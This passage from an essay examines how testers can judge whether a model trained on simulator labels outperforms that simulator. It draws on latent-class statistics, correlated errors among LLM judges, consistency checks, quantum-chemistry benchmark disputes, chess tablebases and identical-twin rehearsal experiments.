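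Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 compounds are easy and 4,000 are hard, and none of the hard ones have been measured. The model and the simulator disagree on 180 easy compounds and 420 hard ones. If the model wins 65% of the easy disagreements and loses 25%, it leads by 72 cases. The hard disagreements could change that lead by anywhere from −420 to +420 cases, so the model's overall lead is between −3.5 and +4.9 percentage points, and the testers cannot tell whether the model or the simulator is better.

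The model's accuracy is just as uncertain. Suppose 2% of the agreed answers on the easy compounds are wrong. If this rate and the 65% both hold for the hard compounds, the model's overall accuracy is 96.0%. If instead 10% of the agreed answers on the hard compounds are wrong, it is 93.2%. Measurements of easy compounds would be the same in both situations.

To extend the correction to hard cases, testers have to assume that measured and unmeasured cases with the same recorded features have the same error rates. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The features might include the number of elements and the model's and the simulator's answers. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods for correcting medical studies in which only some patients had the definitive test. One of the main differences between the methods is whether they assume that data are missing at random.

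If the assumption holds, the testers can give more weight to the kinds of cases they measured too rarely, but they need at least a few measurements of each kind. If nobody has measured a compound of five elements, the testers have no measurements to weight, and they need a stronger assumption about how errors change with difficulty. They might assume, for instance, that the rate of shared errors rises by the same amount with each added element. Measurements of compounds with two, three and four elements could support that trend but could not show that it continues to five.

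Reporting a range is more cautious. If testers assume that shared errors are between one and five times as common on hard compounds as on easy ones, and that the 65% still holds, they would put the model's accuracy between 93.2% and 96.0%, though the factor of five would still be a guess.

Measuring even a few hard compounds can show that an assumed error rate is wrong. If the testers measured 30 hard compounds on which the model and the simulator agreed, and found three shared errors, they could reasonably reject the assumption that the rate is still 2%. At that rate, three or more errors would turn up only about 2% of the time.

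## Can accuracy be estimated with no true answers at all?

For some questions, testers cannot get even a few anchors. If three sources answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently, testers can use a statistical method to estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree with each other. The mathematics is sound and the method has worked well in practice, but a simulator and a model trained on its labels do not make their mistakes independently.

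### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three sources answer the same yes-or-no questions, with accuracies p1, p2 and p3. Suppose also that each source errs equally often whether the right answer is yes or no, and that the sources err independently of one another. Sources 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) of the questions.

Let c12 be twice this agreement rate minus 1. It is 1 if the two sources always agree, and 0 if they agree half the time, as two tossed coins would. Rearranging gives c12 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1), and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 then cancels everything about sources 2 and 3:

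(2p1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, then c12 is 0.48, c13 is 0.32 and c23 is 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so p1 is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the second source and 0.7 for the third, again without using any correct answers.

The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Three sources that always gave the opposite answers would agree with each other just as often, so testers have to assume that the sources are mostly better than guessing, which is usually safe.

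Dawid and Skene introduced a more general version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate how often doctors err when several assess the same patients. Their method allows each doctor to have a different error rate for each true condition. Statisticians call this kind of method latent-class because it treats the truth as a hidden, or latent, category.

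Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate accuracy without true answers if researchers apply both to two groups with different disease rates. Each group's results give three independent numbers, six in all, which matches the number of unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the disease rate in each group. The method assumes the tests work equally well in both groups and err independently.

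Geophysicists have a version for numerical answers called triple collocation, which Ad Stoffelen (1998) developed to compare sea winds from buoys, a satellite and a weather model. If x, y and z measure the same quantity on the same scale, and their errors are independent and average zero, then:

mean squared error of x = mean of (x − y)(x − z)

The true value cancels out of each difference, and the products of independent errors average out.

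The independence assumption can hold quite well if researchers design for it. In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) trained small neural networks to predict from US survey records whether a person had a job. Each network was trained on different people and different features, such as schooling or marital status, and their errors had a correlation of only about 0.02. In one test, 2,000 of the 20,000 records belonged to the rarer category. Corrada-Emmanuel's method estimated 1,776 from the networks' answers alone, while a majority vote on each record gave 3,583. The estimates also imply that the three networks correctly classified 49%, 61% and 75% of those records; the true figures were 50%, 60% and 69%.

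Results with language models are also encouraging. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine small models to 1,560 test questions. When the models were weighted by reliabilities estimated from agreement alone, the combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% using reliabilities taken from true answers and 71.4% using equal weights.

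### Copies and shared teachers

Now suppose the three sources are a simulator that is 90% accurate, an exact copy of it, and an independent source that is 70% accurate. The simulator and the copy always agree, so c12 is 1. Each agrees with the third source on 66% of the questions, so c13 and c23 are both 0.32. The formula gives 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, which is an estimated accuracy of 100% for the simulator and its copy. Its estimate for the third source is 66%, the rate at which that source agrees with the simulator.

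The formula fails in a similar way when the sources are only partly dependent:

| Sources | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, exact copy, independent source | 90%, 90%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 66% |
| Independent model, simulator, second version of the simulator | 95%, 90%, 90% | 88%, 98%, 98% |
| Three models trained on the same simulator | 82%, 74%, 66% | 90%, 80%, 70% |

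In the second row, the two versions of the simulator are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and share 80 of those errors. The model is the most accurate of the three, but the formula ranks it last by ten points.

In the third row, the simulator is 90% accurate, and the models reproduce its answers 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and depart from them independently. Pairs of models agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, exactly as often as the three independent sources in the first example. The formula therefore gives the same estimates as before, but here they measure agreement with the simulator rather than accuracy. Testers who saw only the answers could not tell the two situations apart.

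Triple collocation has the same weakness. If y is a copy of x, then x − y is always zero, and so is the estimated error of x. A GraphCast forecast, the matching ERA5 value and a weather station reading may share errors, because GraphCast learned from ERA5, and ERA5 may already include readings from that station.

The formula is more robust for ranking two sources than for measuring them. Dividing the result for source 1 by the result for source 2 gives:

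(2p1 − 1) / (2p2 − 1) = c13 / c23

The ranking of sources 1 and 2 therefore depends only on which agrees more often with source 3. If source 3's errors are independent of both, the ranking is right even if sources 1 and 2 share many errors. In the first row of the table, for instance, the simulator and its copy correctly tie. In the second row, source 3 is the second version of the simulator, which shares errors with the first version, so the comparison between the model and the first version is unfair.

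Something similar may explain the mixed results of Rozza and colleagues. Their method was good at finding which language models to trust, but its average confidence in the combined answers was 99.1%, although only 76.9% of them were right. The models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Dependent sources are still usable if testers can sort them into groups that are independent of each other. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to recover error rates from three such groups. A simulator and all the models trained on its labels would belong to one group, so testers would need two more groups independent of the simulator and of each other.

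### Can the answers reveal the dependence?

Corrada-Emmanuel has proposed a warning sign that sources' errors are not independent. In a test of 1,000 questions, the true share of yes answers must be a whole number of thousandths. The general formula for that share contains a square root, so it can give a number that cannot be written as a fraction. If it does, the sources did not make independent errors on that test.

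Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, acknowledge that this test has limited practical use, because real sources are nearly always slightly correlated. The test would signal dependence even when the estimates were good. It also misses some dependent sources, including an exact copy. With an exact copy, the square root works out exactly, and the formula treats the simulator's answers as the truth.

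The same paper suggests using four sources, applying the formula to every group of three and checking whether the estimates match. The researchers conjectured that matching estimates would mean independent errors. But four models trained on one simulator could pass this check if their mistakes in copying it were independent. Every group of three would give the same estimates of how accurately each model matches the simulator.

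Even slight dependence between sources can cause large errors. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) describes "blind spots" near which this happens. The simple formula has a blind spot where a source is close to guessing, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Suppose three sources are 90%, 80% and 52% accurate. If a slight dependence raised the agreement between the second and third by one percentage point, the estimate for the first would fall from 90% to 80%. If it lowered their agreement by one point, the estimate would be 148%, which is at least obviously wrong.

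Chang and Zhang (2026) proved in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when AI agents all see each case through a shared representation, such as the features that similar models learn, no calculation on their answers can separate a correct consensus from a mistaken one. This holds for any number of agents. Their answers depend on the truth only through that representation, so the pattern of answers is the same whether the representation tracks the truth well or badly. Latent-class methods find error rates relative to some hidden category, but treating that category as the truth is an assumption. In the third row of the table, the hidden category is the simulator's label.

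*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence because language models share training data, benchmarks and training methods. It therefore gives a range of possible values instead of an exact estimate, like the limits on accuracy when testers know only a model's agreement with a simulator.

### How independent are AI judges?

Developers often ask several language models to grade the same answer and trust the grade if most of them agree. Researchers can measure how independent such judges are by using questions with known answers. They often express the result as an effective number of judges:

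effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are independent, but as one if the judges are identical.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

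The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of this quality. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the actual panel and an independent one.

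These figures may overstate how often the judges were really wrong. People disagree on many of the items, so a model that took the minority view was counted as mistaken even if its reading was reasonable. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found strong dependence among judges in a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five openly available models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

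Newer and more accurate models shared more of their errors. On 400 comparisons, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The three judges were therefore equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation as three models from Google, so choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

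Pairing a leading model with a weaker one reduced the correlation to 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%), so greater independence does not always improve accuracy.

Kim and colleagues had already found in 2025 that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported the same trend with a different measure of similarity. It also reported that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions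 (51% to 41%).

Models trained on simulator labels can have far more strongly correlated errors than these judges. In the comparison by Arróyave and colleagues, even the potential that least resembled DFT had an error correlation of 0.961 with it. By the formula above, DFT and that potential together count as 1.02 independent sources.

### Two worlds with the same data

A developer might only need to know whether to use the model or the simulator, not the model's exact accuracy. Li and Cai proved that answers without any measurements are sometimes not enough to decide even this, and their example is small enough to work through.

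Each case has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random. A supervisor, which could be a simulator, gives the answer 2u + z + v. A student trained on those answers can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
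| More accurate source | Supervisor | Student |

In the first world, for example, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, with mean square 2.25 + 1. The student makes the same error and also misses v, which adds 1. In the second world, v is part of the supervisor's error, so the student reduces its own error by leaving v out.

The cases, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in both worlds. A developer could collect unlimited unlabelled cases and train any number of further students without learning which world is real. Any rule for choosing between supervisor and student must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

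Li and Cai's example also includes a second supervisor, which answers −2u + z − v. To train the best student, the developer should give the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one world, and the reverse in the other. Comparing the supervisors does not help the developer choose between these weightings, because an error that both make does not affect their disagreements.

True answers remove the ambiguity. In this example, one exact measurement would be enough, because the truth always has opposite signs in the two worlds. Noisy measurements require more anchors, especially if the two options are close in accuracy.

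Developers can sometimes replace anchors with outside knowledge, such as the exact rule that produced each supervisor's answers. Li and Cai show that this can settle some choices, but nobody can check such knowledge from unlabelled data. Their results cover squared error and students that learn in a linear way. This limitation matters little for the impossibility result, because one simple case where the data are not enough to decide shows that no method always works.

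### Checks that need no true answer

Some rules hold for every set of true answers, so testers can check whether a set of answers follows them without knowing the true ones. Suppose the woman with the faulty bathroom scale weighs herself, then a suitcase, then herself holding the suitcase. The scale shows 72, 12 and 82 kilos. The first two readings should add up to the third, but they add up to 84, so at least one of the three is wrong. At least one must be off by two-thirds of a kilo or more, because three smaller errors could not add up to a two-kilo mismatch.

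Another scale always reads 3% high. It shows 72.1, 10.3 and 82.4 kilos, which add up even though the woman's reading is 2.1 kilos too high. A third scale has no bias but varies by half a kilo, so it will usually fail the check, even though it measures her weight more accurately than the scale that passes. A failed check proves that the error is at least a certain size, but a pass doesn't limit how large the error can be. Testers would need such a limit on a model's error to show that the model is more accurate than its simulator.

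Conservation laws are checks of this kind. The total mass of air in a weather forecast should stay constant, but a forecast that nothing will change also satisfies that rule. In chemistry, the energy changes around a closed cycle of reactions must add up to zero. DFT always passes this check because it calculates each change as the difference between the energies of two states. A model trained to predict those energies would also pass, and both would pass even if the energies were random numbers.

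Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to tasks where people cannot easily judge the answers. One task was chess, where they tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Across 200,000 such positions, however, it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Wherever the two ratings differ, at least one is wrong.

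The number of errors testers find also depends on how they search. A search designed to find inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

They also tested language models on legal decisions and forecasts. Of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite often failed to add up to one. A new prompt reduced the share of serious failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording seriously changed the forecast rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

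Consistency can still be evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters on questions with known outcomes. On one set of questions, forecasters that broke a rule about conditional probabilities more badly also tended to have larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.92. Other checks were much less informative. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. Part of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

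Consistency becomes weaker evidence of accuracy once developers aim for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of their ten consistency checks.

A model can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several versions of each finance question, for example with the wording or the order of the options changed. Answers that stayed nearly the same across versions were wrong about 6% of the time, against 34% for the rest, so consistency was a useful signal. But so many answers were consistent that they included 60% of all the errors. Comparing the two models would miss some of these errors, because the models made consistent errors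 on the same items 3.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that if two judges give the same answer different grades, at least one of them is wrong, but both can be wrong even when their grades match.

A check can confirm an answer only if no other answer would pass it. Anyone can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Similarly, if a model's predicted flow satisfies the equations of motion everywhere, along with the starting and boundary conditions, and only one solution exists, then the prediction is that solution. This check could show that an emulator is more accurate than a crude solver for the same equations, as in the experiments by Koehler and Thuerey. But it tests the prediction against the equations, so a wrong prediction can still pass if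 the equations leave out part of the physics.

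## Does a better simulator solve the problem?

When measurements are scarce, testers can compare results with those of a more exact simulator, use problems that have exact answers, or rehearse the whole test with a better simulator standing in for the truth.

### How chemists order their simulators

Quantum chemistry is a good place to try the first approach, because chemists know which equation they want to solve. The Schrödinger equation determines a molecule's energy almost completely, but the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists have to approximate for molecules with more than a few atoms.

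Some of their approximations form a ladder called coupled cluster theory. It starts from a simple calculation in which each electron responds only to the average of the others, then adds corrections for the ways electrons avoid one another:

- CCSD corrects for one or two electrons changing their state at a time.
- CCSD(T) adds an estimate for three at a time. Chemists often call it the "gold standard".
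- CCSDT calculates the three-electron part in full.
- CCSDT(Q) adds an estimate for four at a time.

Coupled cluster would give the exact answer if it included every possible correction. A chemist can switch to another version of DFT, but no sequence of versions is sure to lead to the exact answer. However, coupled cluster's corrections require a lot of computation. The computation for CCSDT(Q) grows with the ninth power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 512.

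Diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) instead solves the same equation by letting a large random sample of electron arrangements drift towards the state of lowest energy. DMC would be exact too, except that the chemist has to guess in advance where the electrons' wave function changes sign. The error from that guess, called the fixed-node error, is usually the method's largest.

Because the two methods approximate different things, agreement between them is good evidence that both are right, much as it was with Hacking's microscopes.

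### Two trusted methods disagree

*Interactions between Large Molecules* (Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) compares the binding energies that CCSD(T) and DMC give for eight complexes, which are groups of molecules that attract each other without forming chemical bonds. The binding energy is the energy it takes to pull the molecules apart, given here in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists usually want an error below 1 kcal/mol.

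For five of the eight complexes, the methods agreed to within 0.5 kcal/mol after allowing for their error bars. For the other three they did not:

| Complex | Atoms | CCSD(T) | DMC | Smallest difference within the error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coronene molecules (flat, with seven fused rings) | 72 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| DNA base pair on a larger flat molecule | 101 | 28.7 | 24.2 | 2.9 |
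| Buckyball inside a ring | 132 | 41.7 | 31.1 | 8.3 |

Size alone does not explain the disagreement, since the methods agreed on another complex with 112 atoms. For the buckyball, the disagreement could change the predicted tendency to bind at room temperature by a factor of up to a million.

Al-Hamdani and colleagues also tried two popular versions of DFT. One closely matched CCSD(T) and the other DMC, even where those two methods disagreed. A tester with only one of these methods as the reference would have judged whichever version matched it to be better.

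### What later work has settled

For molecules joined by hydrogen bonds, the error seems to have been in DMC. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, studied two small complexes and relaxed the approximations in both methods. For a pair of acetic acid molecules, DMC gave 20.1 kcal/mol and coupled cluster 19.5. Going beyond CCSD(T) hardly changed the coupled cluster value, but optimizing the places where the wave function changes sign lowered the DMC value to 19.7, which agrees with coupled cluster within the error bars. The optimized calculation took 2.9 million processor-hours, about seven times as many as the ordinary DMC calculation.

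Stacks of flat molecules such as coronene are harder. Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules*, repeated the CCSD(T) calculation for coronene without the shortcuts that Al-Hamdani and colleagues had needed, and got much the same answer. They attributed the disagreement with DMC to the three-electron estimate in CCSD(T), which leaves out a term that matters when electrons shift easily. Restoring that term, in a method called CCSD(cT), removed most of the disagreement.

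That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CCSD(cT) approximates CCSDT, which leaves out the four-electron part. In most small complexes, the error in CCSD(T)'s three-electron estimate roughly cancels the error from omitting the four-electron part, so CCSD(T) is often more accurate than CCSDT, which takes more computation. Semidalas, Boese and Martin (2024) found in *Post-CCSD(T) corrections in the S66 noncovalent interactions benchmark* that this cancellation breaks down for stacked rings, where CCSD(T) tends to overestimate the binding. Their finding supports the DMC results but does not show how much of the gap between DMC and CCSD(T) this overestimate explains.

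Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, therefore estimated the next rungs of the ladder for coronene:

| Method | Source | Binding energy of two coronene molecules (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| DMC | Al-Hamdani and colleagues | 18.1 |
| CCSDT | Fishman and colleagues | 18.9 |
| CCSD(cT) | Schäfer and colleagues | 19.3 |
| CCSDT(Q) | Fishman and colleagues | 19.9 |
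| CCSD(T) | Fishman and colleagues | 20.7 |

If 19.9 is right, both original methods were wrong, CCSD(T) by 0.8 and DMC by 1.8. CCSDT would also be slightly less accurate than CCSD(T), even though it is one level higher.

But nobody has run CCSDT(Q) on coronene. Fishman and colleagues assumed that coronene's corrections behave like those for a stack of two other flat molecules with six rings each, and they had extrapolated those corrections from smaller stacks. The direct calculations cover only much smaller molecules. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) reports them for a pair of benzene molecules, which have one ring each, and a pair of naphthalene molecules, which have two. Together, the corrections beyond CCSD(T) weaken the binding by about 0.05 kcal/mol for benzene and 0.13 for naphthalene, so they are tiny but more than double when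 the second ring is added.

The size of CCSD(T)'s error for the buckyball is still unsettled. Schäfer and colleagues' estimate implies that CCSD(T) makes the binding about 6 kcal/mol too strong. In *Another Angle on Benchmarking Noncovalent Interactions*, Fishman, Lesiuk and colleagues (2024) put the error at no more than 4.5%, or about 2 kcal/mol.

*Efficient first-principles modeling of complex molecular crystals at sub-chemical accuracy* (Shi, Herman and colleagues, 2026) compared CCSD(T) and DMC with measurements for 23 molecular crystals. The two methods each differed from the measurements by 0.8 kcal/mol on average, and from each other by about 0.7. For 21 of the crystals, the measurements were uncertain by about 1 kcal/mol or more, so they could not show which method was better. Shi and colleagues say the cause of the disagreement over two of the crystals, naphthalene and anthracene,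 is still debated.

### When a higher level is real progress

An imperfect simulator can still decide between a model and a worse simulator. Suppose the better simulator's error in some case is at most e. The model's answer differs from the better simulator's by a, and the old simulator's answer differs from it by b. The model's true error is then at most a + e, and the old simulator's is at least b − e. The model is therefore certain to be more accurate if:

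b − a > 2e

If a model is within 1 kcal/mol of CCSD(T) and DFT is 6 kcal/mol away from CCSD(T), then the model is more accurate than DFT as long as CCSD(T)'s own error is below 2.5 kcal/mol. It probably is for coronene. For the buckyball, CCSD(T) and DMC differ by at least 8.3 kcal/mol, so at least one of them is wrong by more than 4. A tester who doesn't know which one is wrong can't use either to show that the model is more accurate than DFT.

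Using a better simulator is progress when chemists have evidence that its error, e, is small in cases like those in the test. It also gives developers better labels, as with the potentials trained on a more accurate version of DFT. But the same problem returns when someone claims that a model beats the better simulator itself, because agreement with that simulator cannot show that the model is correct where the simulator errs.

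The work by Shi and colleagues contains examples of both. They used their CCSD(T) results for the 23 crystals to adjust a version of DFT, which halved its average difference from CCSD(T) on those same crystals. The adjusted version also came closer to CCSD(T) for 13 forms of ice that they had not used for the adjustment. CCSD(T) and DMC agree closely for ice, so the adjusted version is very probably more accurate there. For naphthalene and anthracene, the adjustment may partly have reproduced an error in CCSD(T).

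A more exact method can also fail badly outside its usual range. In *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026), CCSD(T) works reasonably well near a molecule's normal shape. But when the researchers stretched a carbon-chlorine bond to about twice its normal length, the calculated energy collapsed, and CCSD(T) arguably did worse than a method that needs much less computation.

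### Marking a perfect chess player

For some problems the exact answer is available, so e is zero. Chess as a whole is unsolved, but programmers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They store the results in *tablebases*, which give the outcome of each position with perfect play and the moves that achieve it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that ordinary chess programs, called engines, find strong moves in any position but usually cannot guarantee their quality.

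Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used tablebases to check the engine Leela Chess Zero on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A weak early version of Leela's neural network made a mistake in 10% of the positions, and a strong version in 0.23%. When the strong version also searched ahead, with 400 simulations per move, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions.

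*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added a second engine, Stockfish, and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Error rates varied widely between endgames. With a king, bishop and knight against a king and pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in 7.5% of the drawn positions and Leela in 3.6%.

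Suppose testers had no tablebase and graded players by how often they agreed with Stockfish's network. A perfect player can agree with Stockfish only where Stockfish is right, so in those drawn positions it would score at most 92.5%. It could score far lower, because many positions have several equally good moves and it might not choose Stockfish's. A copy of Stockfish would score 100%. Leela could score up to 96%, above the perfect player, if Stockfish also made every mistake that Leela made. Sadmine and colleagues do not report how many mistakes the engines share.

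Leela with search would be a much better marker. On the positions that Haque and colleagues tested, it would penalise a perfect player for a better move only about once in 29,000 positions. Even so, in one position where two king moves win, Leela chose a third that only draws, so a perfect player would have lost a mark. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move there.

### Do solvable cases represent the rest?

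Nobody can run the same check on a full board, and the endgame results are not a reliable guide to accuracy there. Haque and colleagues found that Leela's network erred more often in rare kinds of positions. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions they tested were draws, and the network made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. An average over common positions would almost hide this weakness.

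The direction of the bias is also unclear. A full board allows far more possibilities, which suggests that Leela makes more mistakes there. But according to *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela has particular trouble with zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving, and this is common in endgames. The solved positions could therefore make Leela look worse than it is in the middle of a game. Composed puzzles with known solutions offer another check, but composers choose them for their difficulty. *Chess AI* (2021) describes one famous puzzle that Leela failed to solve after examining 60 million positions, but this doesn't show how often the engine fails.

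In chemistry, two methods' agreement on small molecules has proved a poor guide to their agreement on larger ones. CCSD(T) and DMC agree closely on how strongly a water molecule binds to benzene. The buckyball complex binds about ten times as strongly, but the two methods disagree on it by about a hundred times as much.

Solved cases are most useful for disproving claims. One mistake in a tablebase position proves that a chess engine is imperfect. To use solved cases as evidence about unsolved ones, testers need a reason to think that errors have the same causes in both. They can partly check this by using the engine's results on three- and four-piece positions to predict its error rate on five-piece positions, then measuring the actual rate against the tablebase.

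### Rehearsing with a hidden truth

Weather researchers often test a method in a world where they know everything because they made it. They call the simplest version an identical twin experiment, and *An Assessment of Ensemble Kalman Filter and Azouani-Olson-Titi Algorithms for Data Assimilation* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Researchers run a weather model and treat the result as the true weather.
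2. They take artificial observations from this run, usually with some random error.
3. They start the same model again from a different state and use the observations to correct it.
4. They compare the corrected run with the hidden truth at every point, which is impossible with real weather.

An identical twin experiment is a fair test of the correction method, but it makes forecasts look more accurate than they would be for a real system, because the model has exactly the same physics as its "truth". Suppose a real lake warms by 1°C a day, but a model of it warms by only 0.8°C. In an identical twin experiment, the simulated "true" lake also warms by 0.8°C a day, so once an accurate observation has corrected the starting temperature, the forecast stays right. The same forecast for the real lake would be 2°C too cold after ten days. *A cheap data assimilation approach for expensive numerical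 simulations* (2016) points out that real models have systematic errors, which these experiments leave out.

If the same simulator supplied both the labels and the hidden truth, a test could not show whether a model can beat its simulator. The labels would be perfect by construction, so the model would have no errors to correct.

Researchers can avoid this by using two models. *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability* (2024) describes a design with a "true model" and an "imperfect model" that lacks some of the true model's information. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) suggests that researchers planning future instruments take the hidden truth from a more sophisticated weather model than the one that makes the forecasts.

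Developers of scientific AI models can do the same by training a model on a crude version of DFT, keeping CCSD(T) values hidden, and then checking whether the model came closer to the hidden values than its labels did. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments were tests of this kind, with a weak AI model as the crude simulator. Such a test can also show whether a proposed way of choosing between two models picks the one closer to the hidden values.

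In *Firenze*, Soman, Torkamani and colleagues (2022) constructed an example where agreement with the training labels favors the worse model. They work on software that detects malicious files and websites, where labels are often wrong. They generated a million artificial cases and two models, and chose the numbers to produce this result. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the better model scored 0.95 against the hidden true labels and the other scored 0.90, but against the training labels the better model scored 0.97 and the other 0.98.

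They then tried to identify the better model using rules of thumb, such as that a compressed program file is slightly suspicious. They took the 10,000 cases each model ranked as most suspicious and chose the model whose cases the rules flagged more often. This picked the better model if the rules applied to enough cases and were right clearly more than half the time, but picked the worse one if the rules were mostly wrong. The accuracy of the training labels made no difference.

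This last result is encouraging, but it follows from the set-up, in which Soman and colleagues generated the rules' errors independently of the labels' errors. If real experts wrote their rules after studying the same lists of malicious sites that supplied the labels, the rules and labels could miss the same attacks. The rehearsal shows that the method works when the errors are independent, but not whether they are independent in practice.

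### The gap that stays hidden

A rehearsal measures how well a method closes the gap between a crude simulator and a better one. The method may not do as well on the gap that matters, between the better simulator and the world, because the two gaps may have different causes. For example, the crude simulator may differ from the better one because it solves an equation crudely, while the better one differs from the world because it uses the wrong equation.

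A rehearsal cannot detect errors that both simulators share. Suppose the crude simulator's answer is 10 units too low and the better one's is 4 too low. A model that adds 6 units to the crude answer will match the better simulator's hidden values exactly, though its answer is still 4 units too low. If the model adds 10 units instead, its answer will be correct, but it will be 4 units off in the rehearsal.

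Failure in a rehearsal is therefore often more informative than success. If a method cannot recover a correction that its developers planted, they have little reason to trust it to find one that nobody knows. Success is stronger evidence if the developers repeat the rehearsal with several kinds of planted error, including some that the model can easily learn, because it is most likely to copy those.

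Researchers need some real data to find out whether a rehearsal resembles the real case. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* recommends calibrating simulated tests of new weather instruments against experiments with existing ones. If leaving out a real satellite's data makes real forecasts slightly worse, leaving out the simulated version of that data should make the simulated forecasts worse by about the same amount. Chemists could similarly measure a few dozen compounds and check whether a model corrects its simulator's errors on them about as well as it did in the rehearsal.

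## Could anything test a superhuman claim about values?

If someone in 1700 had built a machine that gave moral judgements and asked a panel of respected Europeans to mark its answers, the machine would probably have lost marks for condemning slavery in every form. It would have scored perfectly by repeating the panel's opinions.

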